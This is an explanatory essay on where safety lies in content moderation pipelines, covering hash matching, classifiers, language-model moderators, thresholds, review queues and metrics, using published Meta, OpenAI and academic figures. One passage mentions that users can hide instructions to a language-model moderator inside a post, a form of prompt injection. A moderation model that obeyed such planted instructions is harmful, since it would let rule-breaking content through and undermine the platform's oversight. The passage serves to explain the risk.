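# Where Safety Resides in Content Moderation Systems That Combine Classifiers and Human Reviewers

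## How a moderation pipeline works and what it means to locate safety in it

Content moderation is the work online services do to find and limit material that breaks their rules or the law, such as threats, fraud, hate speech and images of child abuse. A few volunteers can do this for a small forum, but not for the largest services. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), who worked at Facebook, described how the company handled billions of posts a day with machine learning and thousands of human reviewers. A moderation pipeline is the whole chain from detecting a post to acting on it and correcting the action. Its parts are classifiers (models that score how likely a post is to break a rule), thresholds that determine what action each score triggers, reviewers, appeals, and the people who write the rules and set the budgets.

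When a service misses harmful content or removes something harmless, critics tend to blame one part of the system, whether poor AI, too few staff, or the wrong rules. Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy, and a company that pays for the wrong one may see no change.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a pupil uploads a photograph of a classmate, with a caption that could be an insult or a joke between friends.

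The service first reduces the picture to a short string, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of banned files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes the image or saves it in another format. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example in which software turns a picture grey, divides it into 25 squares and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Two pictures match if their strings differ by less than a set amount. Raising this limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent images that look similar.

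Matching can handle large volumes. According to Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025), the company acted in 2024 on about 1.5 million images and videos that matched known child abuse material, all in private message threads that included a user in the EU. Users appealed about 76,900 of those actions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. That is 2.3 percent of the appeals and 0.12 percent of all matches, though neither figure includes errors that nobody appealed. Matching cannot find an image that nobody has identified before. *Understanding CSAM detection*, from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance on child safety, gives this as a reason for adding classifiers.

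The classmate's photograph is new, so it matches nothing and goes to the classifiers. Say the bullying classifier gives it a score of 0.6 out of 1. The score has no effect until a threshold determines what happens to the post. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post that is almost certainly a violation, and it sends less certain ones to reviewers. YouTube describes the same split but says that in most cases its systems only flag a video for a person to judge. On Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, most removals happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

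With a score of 0.6, the photograph goes to a human reviewer. Facebook's engineers call a review task for one piece of content a job. A user's report can also create a job, although Meta's technology settles some reports without a human. Routing rules then place the job in a queue according to its language, region and suspected violation, and only reviewers with the right skills can draw from that queue. The order of review matters because a post keeps collecting views while it waits. Meta ranks posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A mocking picture with forty views will probably be reviewed after a threat that thousands of people are sharing.

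The reviewer who opens the job may spend a few seconds or many minutes on it, and can leave the post up, take action against it or pass it to someone else. Reviewers often need to pass on possible bullying because, as Meta's *How review teams work* explains, whether a post is bullying depends on the relationship between the people involved, which a stranger cannot easily judge from a caption.

If the reviewer removes the picture, the pupil receives a notice. YouTube, for example, sends an email naming the policy or law behind the removal. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a statement of reasons that discloses, where applicable, whether automated means found the content or played a part in the decision. Platforms also send these statements to the European Commission's public database, which *Trading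 nuance for scale?* (2025) examines. The pupil can then appeal, and at YouTube a person reads the appeal.

Auditors regularly re-examine a sample of reviewers' decisions. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says these audits are meant to keep reviewers consistent and to find gaps in the policy itself. Meta and YouTube also use reviewers' decisions to train their classifiers, which makes the pipeline a loop. If reviewers mistake jokes for bullying this month, the next version of the classifier will probably give jokes higher scores.

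Chatbot companies use a version of the same chain. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff who read the flagged exchange in context. The company can then ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A referral criterion is a rule for when to pass a case to the police or another outside body. It matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because a private conversation has no audience and most of the danger comes from what the user does next.

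### Who does the work

Meta's *Detecting violations* describes how engineers, data scientists and review teams work together to build and update the detection models. Many of the people who judge individual posts work for outside firms. In January 2022, Meta counted over 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies, working from more than 20 sites in more than 50 languages.

That figure predates a large shift toward AI review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that AI tools were handling half of Meta's content review tasks by June 2026, and that the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. Under such a plan, the review stage still exists, but a language model increasingly makes the decisions.

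Hard cases go to smaller specialist teams. A Meta reviewer can pass a post up to subject experts in the Global Operations or Content Policy teams. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle legally required reports to law enforcement.

Policy writers decide what counts as a violation. Meta's *Facts About Content Review on Facebook* (2018) describes a global forum that met every two weeks to discuss changes to the rules, partly in response to new trends that reviewers had noticed. Executives set the budget, which determines the number of reviewers and the share of decisions left to models. Meta's 90 percent target is an example of such a choice.

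### Measuring one day of moderation

Five measures recur in arguments about moderation, and a small invented service can illustrate them. On one day, its users publish 120 posts that break a rule. The service removes 100 posts, of which 90 break the rule and 10 do not. Those 10 are wrongful removals, and the 30 rule-breaking posts still online are misses. Posts on the service get a million views that day, including 1,000 views of rule-breaking posts. The 90 rule-breaking posts that the service removes get 400 of those 1,000 views before their removal, and the 30 misses get the other 600.

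| Measure | Definition | On this day |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of removed posts that did break a rule | 90 of 100, or 90 percent |
| Recall | Share of all rule-breaking posts that the service caught | 90 of 120, or 75 percent |
| Proactive rate | Of the posts the service acted on, the share it found before any user reported them | 80 of 100, or 80 percent, if users reported 20 of them first |
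| Exposure | How often people saw rule-breaking posts while they were up | 1,000 views |
| Prevalence | Share of all views that fell on rule-breaking posts | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1 percent |

These measures can change independently. If the service removed the same posts sooner, so that they collected 200 views instead of 400, exposure would fall to 800 views and prevalence to 0.08 percent, but precision, recall and the proactive rate would not change. If it missed 3,000 posts instead of 30, recall would fall to about 3 percent, but the proactive rate would still be 80 percent. The share of removed hate speech that Meta's systems found first rose from 23.6 percent to over 97 percent, but according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), that rate does not show what the company is missing, and prevalence is the more important metric.

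A service can estimate precision fairly easily by rechecking a sample of what it removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the violations the system missed.

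Prevalence takes a sample of views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define it for the image-sharing service Pinterest as

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received on a given day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. An item with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as an item with one. Pinterest draws a fresh sample every day and has a language model label it. It deliberately samples more of the risky and popular items, then weights the results to undo that choice. YouTube's equivalent, the Violative View Rate in Google's *Transparency Report*, also starts from a sample of views. Because violations are rare, small labelling errors matter a great deal: at a true prevalence of 0.1 percent, a labeller that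 wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand roughly doubles the result.

None of the five measures accounts for how harmful each view of the content is. Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines total impact as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, but the company admits that it cannot put numbers on the impact of each view. It cannot say how many views of hate speech equal one view of terrorist propaganda, so it sorts harms into categories and ranks them.

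### Safety as a fact about outcomes

A safety property is a statement about the outcomes of the whole pipeline, such as "at most five views in every 10,000 fall on hate speech, and at most two removals in every hundred are wrongful." The statement needs both limits because a service could meet the first by deleting nearly everything and the second by deleting nothing.

A classifier's accuracy describes only one part of a moderation pipeline. The same classifier can sit in a pipeline where flagged posts come down within a minute, or in one where they wait two days for a reviewer. A dispute at Meta illustrates the distinction between the classifier and the pipeline. In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that cuts to human moderation had left "skeleton teams" and AI systems that took down legitimate posts. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans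 and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures compare models with people at judging content, while part of the employees' complaint concerned what happens after a mistake, when the user can no longer reach anyone able to correct it.

A simple test for where safety lies is to weaken or strengthen one part of the pipeline (the classifier, thresholds, reviewers, appeals or policy), hold the rest fixed, and see how much total harm changes. The more harm changes, the more safety depends on that part.

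Facebook's engineers built a simulator, QUEST, to answer questions of this kind. Hiring and retraining are hard to reverse, and ordinary experiments work badly because each reviewer serves several queues, so a change to one queue affects the others. The simulator replays past jobs, reviewers' schedules and the growth in each post's views, with one thing altered. In one example, Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving a queue of posts to the reviewers in Texas. Reviewer hours stayed at 1,660, but the hours of work rose from 1,601 to 1,653, so the share of time reviewers were busy rose from 96.4 percent to 99.6 percent. The change in routing increased the average time to a decision about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, with no change in any reviewer's skill or any model's accuracy. The extra harm from the delay depends on how many people saw the posts in the meantime.

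Real platforms rarely change one part of the pipeline while everything else stays fixed. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to world events. A reader who saw only the violence figure might conclude that part of the pipeline had got worse. Outside events could also have affected the nudity figure, so Meta's explanation for that fall deserves some caution, since it rests on a before-and-after comparison.

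Anyone applying the test first needs to decide how long to wait and what to hold fixed. If a company dismisses half its reviewers, the queues lengthen in the first week, and some months later the classifier may also get worse because it lacks new examples to learn from. It makes sense to hold other people's decisions fixed, such as thresholds, rules and budgets, and to wait until the cut has had its full effect. Preventing the classifier's decline then counts as part of what the reviewers contributed.

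Locating safety in a pipeline also requires deciding what to count as harm. A higher threshold for automatic removal usually means fewer wrongful removals but more missed harmful content, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Reporting only one of them can make almost any change look like an improvement, so each needs its own figure.

### Three questions that people confuse

People who argue about moderation are often answering different questions.

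People who ask where safety resides may be asking which part of the system prevents the most harm. They can find out by imagining the system without each part. Without matching against known files, most of the 1.5 million items that Meta caught in private messages in 2024 might have stayed there. This does not mean that Meta should spend its next million dollars on matching, because a part can prevent a lot of harm and still have little room for improvement.

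After a scandal, people usually want to know which part of the system failed. Suppose the classmate's photograph scores 0.6, reaches the right queue and waits nine hours while the whole school looks at it, and then a reviewer removes it within seconds. The classifier flagged it and the reviewer judged it correctly, so the fault lies in the routing or in review capacity, the number of items that reviewers can judge in a given time. If no model had flagged the picture and no user had reported it, the fault would lie in detection. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) draws a similar distinction between the views a post collects before its removal, which critics concentrate on, and content that nobody ever detected or reported, which is the bigger problem in some cases. A single case reveals little about how often either failure happens, and even a part that works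 nearly every time will sometimes produce a terrible failure.

Someone deciding where to spend money needs to know which component is binding now, meaning the one whose improvement would reduce harm most if the others stayed the same. With reviewers busy 99.6 percent of the time, a classifier that found more violations in the uncertain range would mostly lengthen the queue. Hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer harmless posts would help immediately. Once the company has hired enough reviewers, another component will become binding, possibly detection.

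### Five views

There are five competing views of where safety lies. The first is that it lies in detection by classifiers, because only software can examine every post and a violation must be found before anyone can act on it. The second is that it lies in thresholds and routing, because the same score can lead to prompt removal on one service and a two-day wait on another. The third is that it lies with human reviewers, because the meaning of a post depends on context that models miss, and because the models learn from reviewers' judgments. The fourth is that it lies in reports, appeals and outside review, because a platform is badly placed to notice its own mistakes. The fifth is that it lies in policy and management, because a few people write the rules and set the budgets that constrain everyone else in the pipeline.

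## The view that safety lies in the classifier

The case for the classifier starts with volume. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, or at least two billion a day. To look at everything, each of the 15,000 reviewers Meta counted in 2022 would have to judge more than 130,000 items a day. If no software flags a post and no user reports it, it stays up, however good the reviewers and the rules are.

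A classifier can also score a post during upload, before any user can see and report it. For an intimate photograph or a threat that includes a home address, the first few views may do most of the damage.

Automatic removal also spares reviewers from having to watch material such as beheading videos. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, count this among the benefits of automation (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Software is also cheaper. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a language model labelled samples of posts about 15 times faster than a human-only process, at less than a tenth of the cost and with comparable quality.

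There is some evidence that better detection lowers exposure. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell by about a fifth, from 0.19–0.20 percent to 0.15–0.16 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to adjustments in the company's detection technology, though these could include new thresholds as well as better models. In the same quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Unlike a reviewer's mistake, a software fault can affect every post the software checks.

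"The classifier" in this argument covers three technologies that fail in different ways: matching, trained classifiers and language models.

### Matching known files

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that early versions of hash matching were easy to evade with small alterations. Perceptual hashing solves only part of that problem. Matching also misses new images and repeats any error in the database. If someone enters an innocent picture by mistake, the software will block every copy.

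A person judges the original file once, and matching software applies that judgment to each copy without assessing its meaning. This works well for child abuse images because people share the same files repeatedly. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's apps sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. Over 2 million of these were for shared or re-shared photos and videos, though Meta does not say how many it found by matching.

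### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can recognise an insult that nobody has posted before. To build a classifier, experts write guidelines, and annotators use them to label a large set of posts. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, so that its scores fit those labels. The finished model is fast and gives the same post the same score every time.

A classifier's mistakes often come from its training examples, which are labelled inconsistently because annotators disagree about borderline posts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) summarises research showing that classifiers can give unduly high scores to posts that mention a minority group or use dialect. Classifiers also have trouble with counter-speech, where someone repeats an insult in order to condemn it. Enforcing a rule against hate speech can therefore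 wrongly remove posts by the people the rule was meant to protect.

Trained classifiers also go out of date when the rules change, because their training labels reflect the old rules. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) measured this on 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Expert moderators rated how far each post stirred up hostility between men and women, first under one policy and then under a revision with new exemptions. The revision changed the correct label for 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77 to 65 percent, and its recall fell by a similar amount.

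The researchers' own system lost less than two points of precision. It looks up the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of retraining the model, so the system still depends on people who can apply the new rules correctly to old cases.

### Language models that work from the written policy

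A large language model can moderate without any labelled examples from the platform. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. If dealers adopt a new code word for a drug, the company can add a sentence to the policy the same day. A trained classifier would probably need new examples first.

OpenAI notes in its technical report on the model that, despite this flexibility, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that the model can be slow and need a lot of computing power. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) timed Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, at about 49 posts a minute when each post had text and a picture. At that speed, two billion posts a day would take about 28,000 copies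 of the model running continuously. A large service therefore has reason to first run detectors that need less computing power and send the language model only what they flag, but the language model then cannot catch what those detectors missed.

Outsiders can rarely compare such models with a platform's existing system, because they need both the posts and the platform's decisions. The social network Bluesky publishes both. Majumdar and colleagues judged 1,000 randomly chosen posts by hand and found that 2.7 percent broke Bluesky's rules. Bluesky's own system had caught only 12 percent of these violations, though every post it flagged did break the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5, working from the full policy text, caught 67 percent of the violations, and 55 percent of the posts it flagged broke the rules.

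On a service with a million posts a day and the same share of violations, Gemini 3.5 would catch about 18,000 of the 27,000 violations but also flag about 15,000 harmless posts. Bluesky's system would flag no harmless posts but miss nearly 24,000 violations. These estimates are rough because the sample contained only about 27 violations. The comparison is also a weak measure of Bluesky's software, because Bluesky automates the labels for sexual content, graphic media and self-harm but has people assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The system's low recall could come from a staff shortage or a deliberately cautious threshold.

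### When the policy is part of the detector

When a policy writer changes a rule, a trained classifier may not reflect the change for months. With a language model, the policy text is part of the detector, so editing a sentence can change which posts the model flags. Majumdar and colleagues first gave their models only short definitions of each type of violation, then added the reasons behind the rules and detailed instructions with exceptions. Without any retraining, the detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought the better open models closer to the human rate.

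Some of these changes are accidental. Palla and colleagues, who worked at Spotify, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music service. They altered the punctuation in one version of the policy and tightened the phrasing in another. Average accuracy was 79 percent with both, but the model gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. A company that checked only the average would miss those differences. Newer models may be steadier, but a company would have to compare verdicts on individual posts to find out.

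A new policy can also change a model's verdicts too little. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same image under different policies. A policy for medical education, for example, might allow a picture of a naked body that a family service would block. The paper scored each model out of 100 on whether it changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general-purpose models tested, scored about 51. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, scored 2, although it did better than most at ordinary safe-or-unsafe judgments. Such a model may recognise nudity well, but its verdicts may barely depend on the policy it is given. The paper's own model, trained on pairs of conflicting policies, scored 72.

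A language model receives other instructions besides the platform's policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) explains that instructions from the model's developer rank above those of the company using it. A user can also hide instructions to the model inside a post. The paper concludes that a written prompt alone cannot guarantee how the model will behave, and that language models should only assist human decisions.

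This makes it harder to say where safety lies. If a language model lets a threat through, the fault may lie in a badly written sentence in the policy, in how the model applied it, or in both. When the model does well, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the policy, because improving the policy can also improve the classifier.

### Meta's tests of March 2026

*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026), published in March, reports early test results that favour the classifier. Meta plans to deploy more advanced AI systems over several years and to rely less on outside review firms.

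| Meta's claim | What Meta did not disclose |
|---|---|
| The AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams | What share of all such content either of them caught |
| It also made over 60 percent fewer mistakes | How many mistakes there were before, and whether misses count as mistakes |
| It stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts still got through |
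| It works in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, up from about 80 languages | How accurate it is in each language |

How much harm the AI leaves in place depends on the missing baseline. If review teams had caught 10 of every 100 solicitations, the AI caught 20 and missed 80. If they had caught 45, it caught 90 and missed 10. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but does not say how many posts it used, how it chose them or who decided which verdict was right.

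Only one of the results measures exposure directly, and it is much smaller. Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 percent after a broader test of a system that detects fake shopping sites. Catching twice as much of one kind of content does not halve the harm that users see, particularly if the additional content had few views or the offenders soon post again.

An earlier public study, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), compared models with human reviewers on content that advertisers want to avoid. The reviewers had better overall scores in every category, although some models matched their recall. The models tested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence against Meta's newer systems. Meta also reported in December 2025 that language models beat both its existing automation and its reviewers at spotting fake celebrity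 accounts.

Aswad and colleagues welcomed Meta's plan but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged the company to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. According to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board had early access to Meta's system by October, but that access was confidential.

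### Languages with little training data

A classifier can cover a language without moderating it well. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a full day of tweets and found that they performed especially poorly in non-European languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), which concerns safety filters for chatbots rather than social media posts, also found that models distinguished safe from unsafe text better in English than in African languages.

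Researchers have also done less testing in languages with few digital resources. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models to judge text, a task close to moderation. Such languages made up at least half of the languages tested in only eight of the papers. A claim of good performance across many languages can therefore rest mostly on results from languages with plenty of data.

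The gap is not fixed, however. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier built for Singapore that handles English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. The classifier outperformed several commercial and open-source systems across 17 sets of tests, which the paper attributes to good local data as well as the underlying multilingual model. This result suggests that poor detection in a language depends partly on whether a company pays for local examples.

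### A score needs a rule

The main objection to the classifier view is that a score prevents nothing until a rule links it to an action. OpenAI, for example, lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use its model's conclusions.

The rule also depends on a reliable score. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take a written policy and return a verdict with a numerical confidence. Jev's confidence was often useful for choosing which posts people should check, but it was not consistently calibrated. Laya's was less useful. A service that automatically removes everything above 0.8 may wrongly remove more posts than one would expect from that threshold.

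Defenders of the classifier can reply that little judgment is needed between detecting a known child abuse file and blocking it. No context makes the file acceptable, so the service can block every match without human review. The error rate also seems low, since Meta reversed only 0.12 percent of its matches in private messages after appeals in 2024. Someone still has to decide how similar two files must be to count as a match, but that decision matters much less than having the file in the database.

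The reply does not apply to bullying or hate speech, where the same words can be an attack or a joke. Defenders have a better argument here. Moving a threshold trades wrongful removals against misses, whereas a better classifier can reduce both at once. If a cruel photograph and a friendly one both score 0.6, any threshold gives both the same result, and the service needs either a better classifier or a reviewer who can tell them apart.

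## The view that safety lies in thresholds and routing

Two services could use the same classifier and equally good reviewers but still expose their users to very different amounts of harm. One might remove threats that score at least 0.9 and send reviewers everything above 0.5, with the most-viewed posts first. The other might remove threats only if they score at least 0.99 and have reviewers work through the rest in order of arrival.

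People who locate safety in thresholds and routing think this difference often matters more than a better classifier. Thresholds are also easier to change, since a company can move one in an afternoon, while a new model needs fresh labels and training. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) says that adjusting thresholds takes far fewer resources than improving a model's predictions. The paper's software, developed at the South Korean company Hyperconnect, finds a good set of thresholds within seconds.

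### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a post has a probability p of breaking a rule. Let W be the cost of a wrongful removal and M the cost of a miss, measured in the same unit. If the service removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is pM. Removal is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M)

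If a wrongful removal and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.75. For a threat against a named person, a miss might be nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, and the service should then remove the post at any probability above 0.1. A threshold also implies how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Meta's rule of banning advertisers only at 95 percent certainty makes sense if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a miss.

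Most pipelines can also send the post to a reviewer. Let R be the cost of a review, including any harm done while the post waits, and assume the reviewer always decides correctly. A review is then worthwhile when it costs less than either automatic choice, which means p is between R/M and 1 − R/W.

If a miss counts as 10 units of loss, a wrongful removal as 30 and a review as 1, the service should leave up posts scoring below 0.1, remove those above about 0.97 and send the rest to reviewers. If the reviewers become so busy that each review counts as 5 units, the range sent to them shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.83. At 7.5 units it disappears, leaving a single threshold of 0.75. The right thresholds therefore depend on how busy the reviewers are as well as on the losses from the two kinds of mistake.

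### Calibration

The formula requires a probability, and a classifier's score is one only if the classifier is well calibrated. Engineers can check calibration by grouping reviewed posts by score and seeing whether, for example, about 30 percent of those scored 0.3 break the rule.

Poor calibration can make a sensible threshold harmful. Suppose a service considers a wrongful removal three times as bad as a miss and removes everything that scores above 0.75. Its classifier gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.8, but only 500 of them break a rule. If each miss counts as one unit of harm, removing all 1,000 posts does 1,500 units of harm, because each of the 500 wrongful removals counts as three. Leaving them all up would have done only 500.

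Raw scores often have this problem. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020) examined two widely used classifiers on tweets directed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election and found that their raw scores matched human evaluations poorly. The problem grows when a service combines several models. Son and colleagues studied systems that score a picture separately for features such as children, weapons and violence. A children's platform might block a picture that shows a child and either a weapon or violence. A score of 0.42 could be high enough to act on for one feature and too low for another, so each feature needs its own threshold.

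Recalibration replaces each raw score with the share of posts at that score that reviewers found to be violations. This normally leaves one classifier's posts in the same order, so it cannot help the classifier distinguish a cruel photograph from a friendly one. But it can change the order of posts from different classifiers. If 60 percent of the posts a nudity model scores at 0.9 are violations, and 80 percent of the posts a bullying model scores at 0.7 are violations, reviewers should see the bullying post first.

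A company has to repeat this work because users change how they write and what they post. The company also needs verdicts on low-scoring posts, which reviewers rarely see unless it sends them a random sample.

### A million posts

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on these choices. Users of a service publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 break a rule. The service automatically removes the 1,000 posts with the highest scores, and 900 of these are violations. Reviewers then check the 10,000 posts with the next-highest scores. These posts include another 900 violations, and the reviewers catch 810 of those, or 90 percent. In total, the service catches 1,710 of the 3,000 violations.

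| Arrangement | Caught automatically | Caught by reviewers | Total caught | Wrongful automatic removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Reviewers alone, with 10,000 random posts | 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Classifier, then reviewers | 900 | 810 | 1,710 | 100 |
| The same with twice the review capacity | 900 | 1,080 | 1,980 | 100 |
| Higher threshold, released posts unreviewed | 600 | 810 | 1,410 | 20 |
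| Higher threshold, released posts reviewed first | 600 | 1,071 | 1,671 | 20 |

The classifier alone would catch 900 violations. Reviewers alone, given 10,000 posts picked at random, would see about 30 violations and catch 27. That leaves 783 catches that neither could make without the other, because the classifier's scores determine which posts the reviewers see.

Those catches depend on the routing, even though the scores came from the classifier. If the service kept its classifier and its reviewers but gave the reviewers a random selection of the posts left after automatic removal, they would catch about 19 violations, for a total of 919. That is almost 800 fewer than with the original routing.

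Doubling the number of reviewers raises the share of violations caught only from 57 to 66 percent. The next 10,000 posts contain just 300 violations, of which reviewers catch 270, bringing the total caught to 1,980. Reviewers catch three times as many in the first 10,000 posts because they start with the posts most likely to break a rule.

Now suppose the service raises its threshold for automatic removal to reduce wrongful removals, as Meta did in 2025. It automatically removes only 620 posts, of which 600 are violations, so wrongful automatic removals fall from 100 to 20. The other 380 posts, 300 of them violations, stay up for now. If nobody reviews them, the total number of violations caught falls to 1,410.

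The service could instead put those 380 posts at the front of the review queue. They would displace the 380 lowest-scoring posts there, which contain only 10 violations. The reviewers would then see 1,190 violations and catch 1,071 of them, bringing the total caught to 1,671. The service would miss 39 more violations than under the original arrangement but make 80 fewer wrongful removals.

So whether the higher threshold is an improvement depends on the routing. If nobody reviews the released posts, the service accepts 300 more misses to avoid 80 wrongful removals, so the change is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least 3.75 times as bad as a miss. If reviewers see the posts first, the change is worthwhile even if a wrongful removal is only half as bad as a miss, leaving aside the harm done while the posts wait.

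The table also leaves out the reviewers' wrongful removals. Of the first 10,000 posts they see, 9,100 are harmless. If the reviewers removed one percent of those, they would add 91 wrongful removals, nearly as many as the automatic system makes at the lower threshold.

Some companies set a target for precision so that they don't have to put a number on how bad mistakes are. Son and colleagues look for thresholds that catch the most violations while keeping precision at the required level, and they suggest that automatic decisions should be at least as precise as human ones. Such a target can hide less precise decisions near the threshold. In the example, automatic removal has a precision of 90 percent at the lower threshold, but only 79 percent among the 380 lowest-scoring posts it removes. Someone who approves a 90 percent target may not realise that the service is removing some posts on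 much weaker evidence.

### Facebook's review queues

Real services have far more flagged posts than reviewers can handle. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's reviewers judged over two million pieces of content a day at the end of 2021. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 60 billion Facebook posts a month in 2023. If both figures held at the same time, reviewers would see about one post in a thousand, so the choice of which posts to send them matters a great deal.

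Facebook's engineers used the QUEST simulator to compare ways of ordering the queue without trying each one on real users. In the Texas example, a rise in the share of time reviewers were busy, from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, made the average decision seven times slower. Queueing theory helps explain why. In the simplest model, with one reviewer who is busy a share u of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times as long as a review, which is about 27 times at 96.4 percent and 249 times at 99.6 percent. Facebook's queues are too irregular for this formula to give exact answers, so the engineers built a simulator.

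Makhijani and colleagues used it to test a rule for posts that might become urgent cases. Each post's priority was

predicted chance of escalation + α × a term that grows with time in the queue

With a small α, reviewers quickly reach the posts most likely to need escalation, but more of the others miss their deadline. Raising α reduces the number of missed deadlines but makes those urgent posts wait longer. The engineers had to decide how much delay to accept for each group before they could choose a value.

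In another test, the engineers ranked fast-spreading posts by predicted views and gave extra weight to those about civic matters, health or COVID-19. As the weight increased, reviewers covered more of these topics and less of the other popular content. A weight of four achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with a modest loss of overall coverage.

The best routing also depended on the number of reviewers. One arrangement ranked three groups of queues strictly, so that reviewers worked on the top group first. The other gave 60 percent of reviews to the two groups with most of the valuable jobs and 40 percent to the remaining group. Strict ranking did better with few reviewers, and the 60:40 split did better with more. A company that cuts its staff without changing its routing may therefore lose more than it has to. These results indicate only the direction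 of the effect, because Makhijani and colleagues published charts based on simulated data with the scales disguised.

A year later, Avadhanula and colleagues reported a test on Meta's real queues. Meta had many models, each used to detect a particular type of violation, and their scores were not comparable. The company had at first given each type a fixed share of reviewers' time, then switched to ranking every post with one general model. The general model worked better overall but was less precise than the specialised models on their own types of violation.

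The new system brought back the specialised models and continuously recalibrates them. It converts each model's score into a prediction of severity, based on reviewers' recent decisions about posts to which that model gave similar scores, and uses the highest prediction for each post. It updates these conversions every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight. Like other bandit algorithms, it deliberately gathers information about uncertain options. If reviewers have recently judged few of a model's posts, the system ranks those posts somewhat higher so that reviewers see enough of them to establish how reliable the model is.

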